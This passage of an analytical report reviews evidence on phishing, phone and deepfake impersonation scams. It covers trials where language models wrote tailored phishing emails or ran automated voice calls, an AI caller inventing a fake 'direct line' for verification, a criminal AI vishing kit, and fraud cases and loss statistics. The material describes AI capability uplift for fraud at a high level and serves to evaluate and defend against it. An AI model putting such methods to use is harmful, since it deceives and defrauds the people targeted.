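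Verizon's figures on reporting are more directly relevant to checking. In the 2023 exercises, 20% of users reported the simulated phishing, as did 11% of those who had clicked. Employees who clicked and then reported became suspicious too late to avoid the click. Some may have reported the email only because the page behind the link revealed the exercise, so the share of victims of a real attack who would quickly realise their mistake and warn someone is probably below 11%.

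### Early trials of AI-written phishing

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*, Heiding and Park (2024) ran one of the earliest trials of phishing emails written by a large language model, on 112 people they had recruited. Emails that GPT-4 wrote from a few facts about the recipient had click rates of 30% to 44%, compared with 19% to 28% for generic phishing. Emails that people designed with a set of rules for exploiting mental shortcuts had click rates of 69% to 79%.

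*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (Bethany and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial, with about 9,000 employees of a public university. In lateral phishing, the attacker sends the email from an account they have taken over inside the organisation. The AI-written emails could match the human-written ones, but the researchers did not tailor them to individuals.

The best-known result on tailored emails comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), a study of phishing aimed at particular people. Their system searched the web for information about each of 101 volunteers and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the emails. The click rates were 54% for the fully automated emails, 56% when a person helped the AI, 54% for an email by human experts and 12% for an adapted ordinary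 spam email. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), a journal paper by the same researchers, reports the same rates.

With about 25 people in each group, a rate of 54% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 72%. The trial is good evidence that tailored emails got more clicks than the spam, but it can't show that the AI equalled human experts, since either could have been much better. The experts were also at a disadvantage, because they wrote one email for all 25 people in their group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person.

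### A larger trial of personalised emails

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. An AI system started with only an email address, looked for public information about its owner and wrote to them under an invented academic identity. The researchers compared these emails with a generic hand-written password-reset notice and a generic AI-written survey invitation. A senior researcher also wrote personalised emails to 100 people. For each person, the researcher had five minutes to read the same information and two minutes to write.

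| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, AI-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, hand-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The 10.0% is a share of the emails sent, while the other three rates are shares of the emails delivered. The click rate for the AI-personalised emails was 10.4% of those delivered.

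Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by AI nearly tripled the click rate. This probably overstates its effect, because everyone who received a personalised email had public information online, while most of those who received a generic one did not. As a control, the researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have public information. About 7% of them clicked on the AI-written survey invitation and about 5% on the hand-written password notice. Compared with this group, personalisation made people about 1.5 to 2 times as likely to click, which is still a substantial effect.

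The hand-written personalised emails did best, though the sample was small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 34%. The gap between human and AI emails is specific to the models Czybik and colleagues used, which were open models small enough to run on a single graphics card. In a small side test, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so a new trial might well find a smaller gap or none.

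The AI's advantage was speed. The researcher needed seven minutes per email, or about 8.6 emails an hour, which gives about two clicks at a 24% click rate. The automated system produced about 80 emails an hour on one graphics card, at less than three cents each, which gives about eight clicks at a 10% click rate. AI can therefore add a lot to phishing even if it is less persuasive per recipient than a person. This is the uplift in a fast attack that the strong form of the claim requires, but it comes from contacting more people, not from skill at creating pressure.

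### Two studies from Brigham Young University

News reports in September 2026 said research at Brigham Young University showed that people fall for AI-written scams more often than human-written ones. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* gives rates of 28% and 21%. The Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) mentions that recipients ranked the messages by how convincing they were, so these figures are not click rates.

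*Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) appears to be an earlier account of this study. Volunteers told the researchers about their jobs, hobbies and social media posts. GPT-4 and students who had studied phishing wrote text messages based on those details. The students had 15 minutes to write up to four messages, and the researchers removed the poor ones. In interviews, each volunteer ranked 12 messages and marked a cutoff above which they thought the messages would have deceived them.

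According to Paubox's *Study finds some staff cannot spot AI written phishing messages*, 28% of the GPT-4 messages (42 of 150) and 21.3% of the student messages (32 of 150) ranked above that point. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 points in GPT-4's favour, so the study doesn't show that either was better. The volunteers were barely better than chance at identifying which messages were AI-written, with 52% correct.

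The second study, *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), tested how much workplace details make a phishing email more persuasive. In the study, 180 working adults in the US were told they would see simulated phishing emails and asked what they would do with each one. GPT-4o wrote the emails using four levels of information about the recipient. The lowest level included only the person's workplace, and the highest added their name, job title, responsibilities, a coworker's name and a shared project. The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% at the lowest level to 43.0% at the highest.

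KSL also reports that messages mentioning a coworker are 2.3 times more likely to get a click than those from a generic organisation. This number seems to come from the *Engineered Persuasion* survey, in which participants chose whether to open a link but did not actually click on one. The odds of choosing to open the link were 2.29 times as high at the highest level of information as at the lowest. An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities, and the share choosing to click rose by about a third.

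The survey is more useful for its data on checking, which most phishing trials don't record. Among answers other than "open the link", about half were to investigate further at every level of detail. As the emails became more personal, reporting fell from 37% to 28% of these answers and deletion rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave the same way at work, personalisation also helps an attacker when recipients don't click, because deleting an email doesn't warn anyone else.

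### Why the rates run from 1% to over 50%

The published rates differ so much mainly because the studies measured different acts by different people in different circumstances.

| Study | People | Messages | What counted | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verizon | Staff of many organisations | Simulated phishing emails | Click | 1.4% (median) |
| Czybik and colleagues | University staff who expected a phishing exercise | Generic | Click | 3.7% and 4.1% |
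| Czybik and colleagues | University staff who expected a phishing exercise | Personalised by AI | Click | 10.0% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Volunteers who expected marketing emails | Adapted spam | Click | 12% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Volunteers who expected marketing emails | Personalised by AI | Click | 54% |
| Francia and colleagues, text messages | Volunteers in interviews | Personalised by GPT-4 | Judged deceptive enough | 28% |
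| Francia and colleagues, survey | Workers who knew the emails were phishing | Four levels of workplace detail | Stated intention to click | 31.9% to 43.0% |

Recruitment probably explains much of the gap between the two trials of AI-personalised email. Heiding and colleagues offered volunteers a five-dollar gift card and told them to expect targeted marketing emails, so the volunteers had reason to expect an unfamiliar email with a link. Czybik and colleagues had to warn staff of a phishing exercise a week in advance and tell them to delete anything suspicious. Even the adapted spam had a click rate of 12% among the volunteers, about three times the rate for generic emails at the German university.

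The base rate, which is the click rate for a generic phishing email in the same setting, also depends on how many recipients see the email. A mailing to every employee includes people on leave and people who rarely use their accounts, whereas volunteers who have just joined a study are likely to read its emails. Comparing emails within a study is therefore safer than comparing them between studies. Personalised AI emails were 4.5 times as effective as the generic one in the trial by Heiding and colleagues, and 1.5 to 2 times as effective in the fairer comparison from the German trial. These ratios differ less than the raw click rates of 54% and 10%.

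Stated intentions are different again. The survey participants knew that every email was phishing and still chose to open the link 37% of the time overall, so they must have been answering as if they didn't know. They also had to choose one of four actions, which didn't include doing nothing, even though that is what most people do with most emails.

The share of staff who click also depends on the length of the trial. If each email has a 10% click rate and people's responses are independent, about 65% of staff will click at least once in ten emails. A company could truthfully report either figure, so a headline about how many employees "fell for phishing" means little without the number of emails each one received.

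### Whether urgent lures get more clicks

Phishing trials have some of the features that current AI tests lack, according to the weak form of the claim. The recipient decides on a single act, can check with someone first, and usually doesn't know that that particular email is a test. But none of the AI trials above randomly assigned people to get the same email with or without a deadline. In the 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues, the experts' email combined scarcity with authority and an offer relevant to academics, so any of these could explain its advantage over the spam.

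The next best evidence comes from comparing lures, the stories used in phishing emails. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months with more than 19,500 employees of the UC San Diego Health hospital system. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. The choice of lure affected click rates far more than the training the study was testing.

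Urgent phishing emails are often about password problems, which threaten the reader with losing access. News about holidays gives much less reason to hurry, but it had about 17 times the click rate. Similarly, in the German results, the generic password-reset notice had a click rate of 4.1%, about the same as the survey invitation. Both had lower click rates than the personalised emails, which were mostly about conferences, seminars and possible collaborations.

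*Watch out*, a TechRadar article by Fadilpašić (2026), reports that announcements of new technology, gifts and insurance claims work best on employees. The success of gifts is surprising, because in the laboratory studies by Lyu and Tornblad and their colleagues, people saw through offers of gain more easily than threats of loss. This may be because a small gift from an employer is more believable than a windfall from a stranger. In the *Engineered Persuasion* survey, too, more participants commented that benefits, favours and rewards made a message more convincing (72) than less convincing (23).

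Comparing lures by subject is a crude way to study urgency, because a gift offer can expire tonight and a password notice can allow a month. Staff have also seen many more warnings about password emails than about holiday policies, so a password email could get few clicks even if its urgency helped. These results show that an email can get clicks from nearly a third of a hospital's staff without a threat, but not how many would have clicked if the holiday email had carried a deadline.

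Recipients give mixed accounts of pressure. Czybik and colleagues invited people to fill in a questionnaire after they clicked, and recipients of the AI-personalised emails reported feeling minimal pressure to click. But the researchers received only 19 complete answers across all email types, so this is little more than anecdote. In the *Engineered Persuasion* survey, participants said in 43 comments that urgency made an email more convincing and in 39 that it made it less so. Some participants took a deadline as a sign that the email was genuine and important, and others as a sign of fraud.

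An almost even split like this could hide large effects on individuals that cancel out in the average. An attacker would benefit from that, because the attack depends on the people who respond, and those who become suspicious do it almost no harm unless they report the email. However, people gave these comments afterwards to explain how they judged emails they knew to be fake, and people often don't know what influenced them. *Engineered Persuasion* also left the model free to choose the tone of each email, so the urgent emails may have differed from the others in many ways.

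Verizon's 2026 edition makes a stronger claim about urgency. It describes attacks in which a malicious web page poses as a routine check that the visitor is human and gets them to run harmful commands on their own computer. It says attackers use urgency and distraction to get past people's usual caution. That is a plausible account of how attackers design these pages, but Verizon doesn't compare them with less urgent versions. These attacks also made up only about 2.7% of those that browser security tools blocked in its data.

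The strong form of the claim requires that people comply more often with an urgent request than with the same request without the urgency. The field evidence leaves this open, but it does count against the stronger idea that phishing needs urgency to succeed.

### Relevance to the recipient's work

The NIST Phish Scale offers another explanation for why some lures get so many more clicks than others. Michelle Steves, Kristen Greene and Mary Theofanos developed it at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help organisations interpret their click rates. A low rate might mean that staff are careful or that the email was an obvious fake, and the scale helps organisations tell which.

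The scale rates how difficult an email is to recognise as phishing. It considers the number of visible cues, such as spelling mistakes, a mismatched web address or a generic greeting. It also considers premise alignment, which is how well the email's story fits the recipient's work and circumstances. An email with few cues and a close fit is rated very difficult. For example, a fake invoice might be very difficult to recognise for someone in accounts but easy for a nurse who never handles invoices.

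The scale treats a sense of urgency as a visible cue, which makes an email easier to recognise as phishing. But worry about what will happen if the recipient doesn't click adds to premise alignment, which makes the email harder to recognise. This matches the divided comments in the survey and suggests that a deadline helps an attacker when the recipient finds the consequence believable and hurts when they don't.

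Relevance explains the main lure results without any appeal to urgency. A change in holiday rules affects every hospital employee, and academics often receive conference invitations. In the Brigham Young study, text messages about people's jobs were the most convincing. In *Engineered Persuasion*, participants said 220 times that personal or work-related details made an email more convincing and 109 times that such details made it less convincing. Most of the negative comments were about wrong or vague details, such as a reference to a task outside the person's job.

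But more personal information doesn't always make an email more relevant. In the German trial, the AI-personalised emails had click rates of 12.7% and 12.1% among people with little or a moderate amount of public information, but only 6.3% among those with the most. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and drift from the facts in them, which made the emails less specific. People with large public profiles may also be warier. They clicked slightly less on the generic emails too, though that difference could be due to chance.

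Rozema and Davis (2025) found some evidence that the Phish Scale predicts behaviour. They tested phishing training on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company, and click rates were 7% for emails the scale rated easy to detect and 15% for those it rated hard to detect. This supports the scale as a whole but not relevance in particular, because an email can be hard to detect because it fits the recipient's work or because it contains few mistakes. The difference is also much smaller than that between the hospital's holiday and password emails, so the scale probably misses much of what makes a lure work.

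Relevance and urgency can also work together. A payroll deadline is urgent only to someone who expects to be paid. A relevant email may also get people to act quickly because it seems routine rather than because they feel hurried. To separate the effects of relevance and urgency, an organisation would have to vary them independently, for example by sending staff a relevant or irrelevant message, with or without a deadline.

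Few organisations are large enough to test reliably whether a deadline changes click rates. If 4% of people click on an email without a deadline and 5% click on the same email with one, an experiment needs about 6,700 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about 13,400 people for two versions, more than in the whole German trial. Verizon's contributors ran 8,395 email campaigns, which would probably have been enough to detect even a small effect if they had randomly assigned deadlines within the campaigns.

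## Trials and reported cases of impersonation by phone, video and in person

Unlike a phishing email, a caller or visitor can respond as soon as the target hesitates or raises a doubt. They can also keep the target listening and talking, which leaves less attention for weak points in the story and makes it awkward to stop and ring someone else. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson, in *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, argue that people on a live call feel pressed to respond quickly and have less time to think than with an email. If so, a call creates some time pressure even when the caller mentions no deadline.

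Live contact also makes it harder for software to stop the attack. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) quotes the security company Mandiant as saying that attacks with "a live person steering the conversation in real-time" resist automated defences much better than email phishing does. But the target can ask a question that the attacker can't answer, and a human attacker can usually talk to only one person at a time.

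It is hard to measure how much live contact increases compliance. Bullée's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Experimental social engineering*, tested three channels on staff who had received no warning. About 19% complied with a generic email and 29% with a personalised one, compared with 40% on the phone and 59% in person. However, the emails asked for personal information, the callers asked people to run untrusted software, and the visitors asked for office keys, so the different requests may explain some of the difference in compliance.

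### Office visits and phone calls to staff

Strangers visited employees in their offices and asked them to hand over their keys. The researchers had given some of the staff a leaflet about such tricks beforehand, and 37% of this group handed over their keys, compared with 59% of the others. These percentages and the total of 162 people imply counts of 17 out of 46 and 68 out of 116. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 5 to 38 percentage points, so the leaflet probably helped, but it's unclear how much.

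An earlier analysis, apparently of the first 118 visits, also tested authority. About half of the 31 visitors claimed authority when they made their request, and this made no significant difference. But with around 59 employees in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect of 20 percentage points. A confident stranger who asks for a key may also seem to have some authority without claiming any. The visits could isolate the effects of authority and of a warning, but they did not test urgency.

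The results of the phone trial are less certain. *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, describes how four students phoned 48 academic staff at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, told them their computers were sending spam, and asked them to download and run a program. Of the 26 staff who had not been warned, 12 did so (46%), compared with 1 of the 11 warned a week earlier (9%) and 6 of the 11 warned two weeks earlier (55%).

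Bullée and colleagues conclude that warnings work only in the short term. This is plausible, but one or two different decisions would have changed the result. They report a *p*-value of 0.03 for the comparison between no warning and a warning one week before, but Fisher's exact test, which suits groups this small, gives about 0.06. They also counted anyone who couldn't remember the warning as unwarned, which removes the least attentive people from the warned groups and could make a warning look more effective than it was. In the thesis, which covers 92 calls, 17% of warned staff complied, compared with 40% of the rest.

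Every target on the phone heard the same script, so the trial can't isolate the effect of any one principle of influence. *Psychological manipulation*, Bullée's summary for CREST, a British centre for security research, attributes the tactic to reciprocity, the feeling of owing something in return for a favour. The caller offered help but also used other techniques, and no group received the request without the offer.

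The summary also reports a survey in which academic researchers in the Netherlands predicted their own behaviour. None said they would install software after a cold call, and 3% said they would give a stranger their office key. People who imagine a scam already know it is one, which may explain most of the gap between these answers and the trial results. The gap is a reason for caution about any study that asks people what they would do on a call.

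Workman (2008), in *A test of interventions for security threats from social engineering*, combined a questionnaire with observations of how people behaved. Commitment, trust, obedience to authority and people's assessment of the threat were all strongly associated with whether attacks succeeded. Workman measured how inclined people were to obey, while Bullée's team varied whether the visitor invoked authority, so this finding is compatible with the null result for authority in the office visits. Workman's associations can't show that making someone more trusting, for example, would make them comply more often.

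### What live and recorded callers obtained

Harris and colleagues studied which features of a scam call make it succeed. They recruited 186 students at the University of California, Irvine, who knew that they would receive a scam call within the next three months. The callers posed as university staff and asked for one piece of personal information, which 58 students (31%) gave.

This figure mostly reflects harmless disclosures, since email and postal addresses account for 50 of the 58 successes. Only one of the 58 students asked for a social security number gave it, and none of the 17 asked for a driver's licence number did. The caller's story also mattered. Calls supposedly from the registrar's office succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 6% for calls about parking, partly because many of the students had no car. This fits the evidence from email that relevance is important.

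The researchers built 27 scripts by combining three identities, three requests for each identity, and three lead-ins to the request. Some lead-ins threatened bad consequences, while others were close to neutral. Comparing them would show something about pressure on a live call, but the published analysis covers only the identity, the information requested and the delay since the warning. Harris and colleagues have released the recordings and script numbers, so someone could still make the comparison, although each script has only about seven calls.

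The design also limited the caller's ability to adapt, which is much of what makes a live caller dangerous. The researchers counted a call as a failure if the student's questions forced the caller to depart significantly from the script, whereas a real attacker would have answered and carried on. The students were also on their guard, so the trial probably understates what a skilled caller could obtain from them.

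For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) sent recorded calls without warning to 3,000 staff at Arizona State University, asking for the last four digits of their social security numbers. 148 people (4.9%) entered at least one digit. After removing those who later said the call hadn't convinced them, the researchers estimated they had possibly tricked 3.7%. Most of the calls reached voicemail, so the rate among people who heard the message was higher.

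These calls provide a randomised comparison of threats (a tax lawsuit or withheld pay) and rewards (an unclaimed tax refund or a bonus). They possibly tricked 23 of the 600 people who received a threat and 19 of the 600 who were offered a reward, which isn't a significant difference. Calls posing as the employer possibly tricked 6.5% of people, compared with 0.5% for calls posing as the tax authority. The similar results for threats and rewards count against the idea that phone fraud works by frightening people, though a threat isn't the same as a deadline.

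The trial also shows how slowly an organisation can react to a fast attack. The university's journalism school recognised the calls as a scam within two hours and 45 minutes, but didn't email a warning to its staff until nearly four and a half hours after the first call. Over the whole trial, 112 people who had missed a call rang the number back. Ringing back gives people time to think, but it doesn't verify who called if the attacker supplied the number.

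### AI voices on the phone

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large trial of an automated caller ("vishing" is short for voice phishing). The researchers asked 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and answer three phone calls, all conducted by a language model with a synthetic voice. In one of the calls, the model tried to obtain the chief executive's phone number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number, all fictitious.

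The AI got the information from 124 of the 240 people (52%). The researchers ran four groups of 60 in sequence, with increasingly explicit warnings. The disclosure rate fell from 77% in the first group, which was told only to be professional, to 33% in the last, which was told that phone fraudsters had already attacked the company.

These rates are a poor guide to how often a real secretary would comply, because the participants had nothing to lose. Half of those asked for the invented social security number gave it, but only one in 58 of the students in the trial by Harris and colleagues gave a real one. The studies differ in other ways, including that the students had been warned in advance, but such a large gap suggests that role-play greatly inflates compliance.

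The fraudulent calls lasted 109 seconds on average. Those that succeeded averaged 92 seconds, which implies about 127 seconds for those that failed. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that longer conversations may give people more chances to notice the attack. But the AI was supposed to end the call once it had the information, so success itself made calls shorter. The trial shows that a model can complete this kind of attack in under two minutes, much less time than the chats in most persuasion experiments last.

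Of the 116 people who didn't disclose the information, 48 did something close to checking the call. They put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or asking for an email to the company's general address. This ended the attack, but the researchers had told the model not to insist too much, and a more persistent caller might have persuaded some of these people. An attacker can also exploit the wish to check. When one participant asked for the caller's phone number, the model invented a direct line and presented it as a way to verify the call.

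Recognising that a caller is a machine is evidently not enough to make people refuse it, particularly now that many legitimate callers use synthetic voices. Once participants knew that the callers were AI, 82% said they had suspected it immediately or after a few exchanges, though hindsight may exaggerate this figure. In the week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues, volunteers also trusted the AI partner more than the human one, yet identified it accurately afterwards.

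Later studies have tested better voices, though mostly without a live call. In the largest, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked whether they would comply. Across five scenarios, 16.5% said they would or might. The highest rate was 36%, for a caller posing as a relative in distress.

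The best AI voices did about as well as human ones, and people's ratings of how persuasive the caller was predicted their answers better than anything else the researchers measured. But listeners couldn't ask the caller questions, the caller couldn't respond to their doubts, and the relative in distress wasn't the listener's own. The 36% could be too low, because Bullée's survey suggests that people underestimate how readily they would comply, or too high, because counting "might" as compliance raises the rate.

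Heiding and colleagues think that the main danger at present comes from the low cost of AI calls, not from new or superhuman persuasion. They estimate that phone fraud loses money if the callers earn American wages, but that several AI models could make it profitable. Figueiredo and colleagues put the running cost of an attack at about 39 cents per call in 2024. The comparison with American wages favours AI, since criminal call centres can operate where labour is cheaper and some scam operations use forced labour. Still, an automated caller can hold many conversations at once, so AI could aid phone fraud as it does email fraud, by allowing more attempts.

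In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), 14 people in seven pairs of relatives or friends took part in a simulated scam that used one person's cloned voice and trusted number to call the other. Participants considered the scam highly persuasive, especially for a family emergency, but the published summary gives no compliance rate. The only immediate defence they saw was a family codeword.

*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) reports on focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94. Many already checked suspicious messages with trusted relatives, and many had agreed on codewords with their families. One had fended off an impersonator by asking a question that only the family could answer. Such a question is unusually useful against a rushed attack because it takes seconds and doesn't require hanging up. However, people may not do what they say in a focus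 group when someone is crying on the phone.

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, recorded the openings of four scam calls in both calm and urgent tones, with human and AI speakers. Their 22 listeners correctly identified the speaker as human or AI 37.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. With so few clips, a few misleading ones could explain a score below chance. The listeners judged only whether the voice was human, not whether they would do what it asked. None of these AI trials tested whether people are more likely to comply with the same live caller when the caller sets a deadline.

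### Three reported frauds

Reported cases involve real stakes, which trials lack. In the three cases below, the order of events is fairly clear, but the public record is not detailed enough for a minute-by-minute timeline.

In July 2025, a woman in Dover, Florida, answered a call that seemed to come from her daughter's number. She told local reporters that she heard her daughter's voice, crying and saying that she had caused a car accident. A man posing as a lawyer then asked for $15,000 in cash for bail and told her not to tell the bank what it was for. She withdrew the money, and a driver collected it. A caller later demanded another $30,000, but this time the family reached her daughter, who was at work.

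The trip to the bank and the wait for the driver left time to call the daughter. The fraud depended on the mother believing that she already knew where her daughter was and what had happened to her, rather than on her having only seconds to act. The instruction about the bank also reduced the chance that a cashier would question the story. This resembles the threat model, in which an attacker can succeed by delaying verification as well as by rushing the victim.

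The fraud against Arup, a British engineering company, took longer. In January 2024, an employee in Hong Kong received a message, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. According to Hong Kong police, the employee suspected phishing but put this aside after a video call with what looked and sounded like several colleagues. The employee then sent about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts in 15 transfers. Press reports based on police briefings put the time from first contact to discovery at about a week, which fits poorly with the "same-day" label in Ashraf's coding of the case.

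Police said that the fraudsters had probably prepared the video in advance and that the fake colleagues barely interacted with the employee. If so, the call worked without the fraudsters having to answer any doubts in real time. It mainly served to falsely confirm the suspicious message. The employee could have contacted head office independently before any of the transfers, and an enquiry to head office eventually exposed the fraud.

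The third case comes from a lawsuit that the household goods company Clorox filed in California in July 2025. Clorox alleges that in August 2023 an intruder made several calls to the help desk its employees use when they can't log in. Cognizant, the contractor that ran the desk, allegedly reset passwords and additional login protections without verifying who was calling. Clorox puts its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant disputes responsibility and says Clorox had hired it only for a narrow set of help-desk services.

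The quoted parts of the calls show little sign of pressure. The caller seems to have made an ordinary request, which the agent treated as routine. Agents could have checked the caller's identity before each reset, and Clorox says its procedures required them to. The case suggests that single acts and missing checks matter, but it is a poor example of urgency.

| Case | Contact time | Decision window | When checking was possible | Slower preparation |
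| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Florida, 2025 | Several calls, of unpublished length | Long enough to visit a bank | Before the withdrawal and before the driver came | No earlier contact reported |
| Arup, 2024 | A video call and messages over about a week | No deadline made public | Before the first transfer and between transfers | A message about a secret transaction |
| Clorox, 2023 (alleged) | Several phone calls | No deadline apparent | Before each reset | No earlier contact established |

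Other organisations have faced attacks like the Clorox intrusion. According to the North Carolina Department of Information Technology, a phone-based extortion campaign compromised dozens of organisations in 2025. The attackers persuaded employees to disclose login details and authorise a malicious version of a legitimate program. Each is a single act that a person can complete during one call.

### Slow preparation before a short demand

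Cases like Arup don't fit neatly into either fast or slow fraud, because the contact is long but the decisive act can still take a few minutes. At Arup, the first message set up a secret transaction, the video call made it believable, and the requests for money followed. In the romance-baiting trial by Gressel and colleagues, a week of conversation similarly came before one request to install an app.

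An attacker can also prepare without contacting the target. Cloning a daughter's voice requires a recording of it, and impersonating an employee requires at least a name. The target experiences only the call, so a fraud can seem sudden even if the attacker worked on it for days. AI might help with both this preparation and the call, which makes it harder to compare its uplift in fast and slow attacks.

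After enough earlier contact, the final request may need no deadline, but a cold caller has to establish an identity and persuade the target to act in the same conversation. A test with a single cold call would miss a model that is good at building trust over weeks but poor at cold calls.

### What case reports can establish

A well-documented case shows that a mechanism can work on a real person with a lot to lose. The Arup fraud, for example, shows that a video call can overcome suspicion raised by an email. Reported cases don't show how often this happens, because newspapers report large or unusual losses and rarely cover someone who hangs up on a fake lawyer. Companies may also conceal an intrusion or never discover how it began.

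Complaint records are a little better because they include some failed attempts. According to Bullée and colleagues, 856 people complained to the Dutch Fraud Help Desk in 2014 about callers offering fake technical support, and 88 of them (10%) admitted paying. Nobody knows how many calls the scammers made. People who lose money may also be more likely to complain than people who recognise the scam, or less likely because they are embarrassed, and either would distort the percentage.

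Reports are often weakest on whether the attacker used AI. The family in Florida concluded that software had cloned the daughter's voice, but a frightened parent can also mistake a stranger's sobbing for their own child's. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), a survey of the field, begins its table of voice-cloning frauds with a British energy company that lost $243,000 in 2019 to a caller who imitated the voice of its German parent company's chief executive. The public account of that case came from the company's insurer and rests largely on the victim's memory of the voice.

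People are also becoming more likely to mistake real speech for AI. Müller (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 listeners. They recognised fake speech about as well as listeners had in 2021 (71% compared with 73%), but their accuracy on real speech had fallen from 73% to 64%, so they called more than a third of the genuine clips fake. The listeners were looking for fakes, so fraud victims could make this mistake at a different rate, but a victim's belief that a voice was artificial is weak evidence on its own.

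Investigators can confirm the use of AI more reliably by examining the attacker's tools. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) describes a criminal service, analysed by the security company Group-IB, in which a language model with a synthetic voice poses as a bank employee and conducts the whole conversation. Criminals therefore have access to the kind of system Figueiredo and colleagues built for their experiment. The service's existence doesn't show how many people it has called or how many complied.

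## How long scams take and where the losses fall

Individual cases can't show whether most scams are fast or slow, or which kind costs more. Surveys of victims give some idea of how long scams last, and most of the scams described in them ended within a day. But complaints and bank records show that the largest losses come from frauds that usually last for weeks or months.

### What victims say about duration

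The largest survey on this question is the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025), for which 46,000 adults in 42 markets completed a 15-minute online questionnaire. About 27,000 of them said they had experienced a scam in the past 12 months. The alliance asked them how long the most recent scam had lasted, from first to last contact with the scammer. It lasted minutes for 47%, hours for 17%, and a day or longer for 31%. The share that ended within a day ranged from 60% in Asia to 76% in South America.

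Many of these experiences were failed attempts, which the alliance also counted. Only about 11,000 of the 27,000 people had lost money. The answers about investment scams show that people understood the question broadly. The number who reported one equals more than a quarter of everyone surveyed, but only 23% of everyone surveyed had lost money to a scam of any kind. An attempt that the target sees through is likely to end quickly, so including failures probably makes successful scams look faster than they are.

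The question also measures contact time, not the decision window. The alliance suggests that the speed of scams reflects urgency and emotional pressure, but the most common type was the shopping scam, in which someone pays for goods that never arrive. Such a scam can be over in minutes without any pressure, because the buyer already wants the goods.

Survey respondents may also fail to connect a friendly message in March with a theft in June, and those who are still being deceived can't report it. FBI agents contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud during 2025, and 78% didn't know they were being scammed, according to the bureau's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. In a survey, those people would presumably have said that nothing had happened. An online panel also leaves out people who rarely use the internet, some of whom lose money to phone scams.

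Kaspersky's *Scam Cartels Targeting Brits' Wallets by Messaging Apps* (2026) comes closer to measuring the time before the decisive act. Among British victims of messaging scams, 56.7% handed over money or personal information within 30 minutes, and 12.2% did so in less than five. Victims lost £458 on average, and 9% lost more than £1,000. The survey leaves out people whose scam did not involve messages.

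Kaspersky's announcement gives no sample size, but most of its percentages match fractions of 251 (110 out of 251 is 43.82%, for example), so the survey probably had 251 respondents or a small multiple of that. With a sample that small, the true share of victims who acted within 30 minutes could easily be several points higher or lower.

Both surveys have commercial interests behind them. Kaspersky sells security software and recommends it in the same announcement. The alliance's report includes forewords from Mastercard and Feedzai, which sells fraud detection to banks. These companies benefit if people believe scams happen too fast for anyone to stop without software. The numbers may still be right, but figures from an independent source would be better.

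The alliance has since added validation, stricter quality checks and clearer loss calculations, which it describes in *Measuring What Matters* (2026). *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026), its survey of 3,110 American adults, found that 9% had lost money or data. The 2025 survey found that 24% of adults in the US, Canada and Mexico had lost money. The two groups differ, but such a large gap suggests that the older method counted too many people as victims.

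Neither the alliance nor Kaspersky reports losses separately for fast and slow scams. The best available substitute is to look at losses by type of fraud and judge how long each type usually takes.

### Complaints and losses in the United States

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. Phishing had the most complaints, and investment fraud had the largest losses. The table shows these two types and four others that are relevant to how long scams take. The averages are total losses divided by complaints. The last column is a judgement, because the FBI doesn't publish how long each fraud lasted.

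| Type | Complaints | Losses | Average per complaint | Usual speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,127 | Mostly brief |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,610 | Mostly brief |
| Tech and customer support | 47,794 | $2,135 million | $44,664 | Mixed |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3,047 million | $123,005 | Mixed |
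| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,126 | Mostly slow |
| Investment | 72,984 | $8,649 million | $118,500 | Mostly slow |

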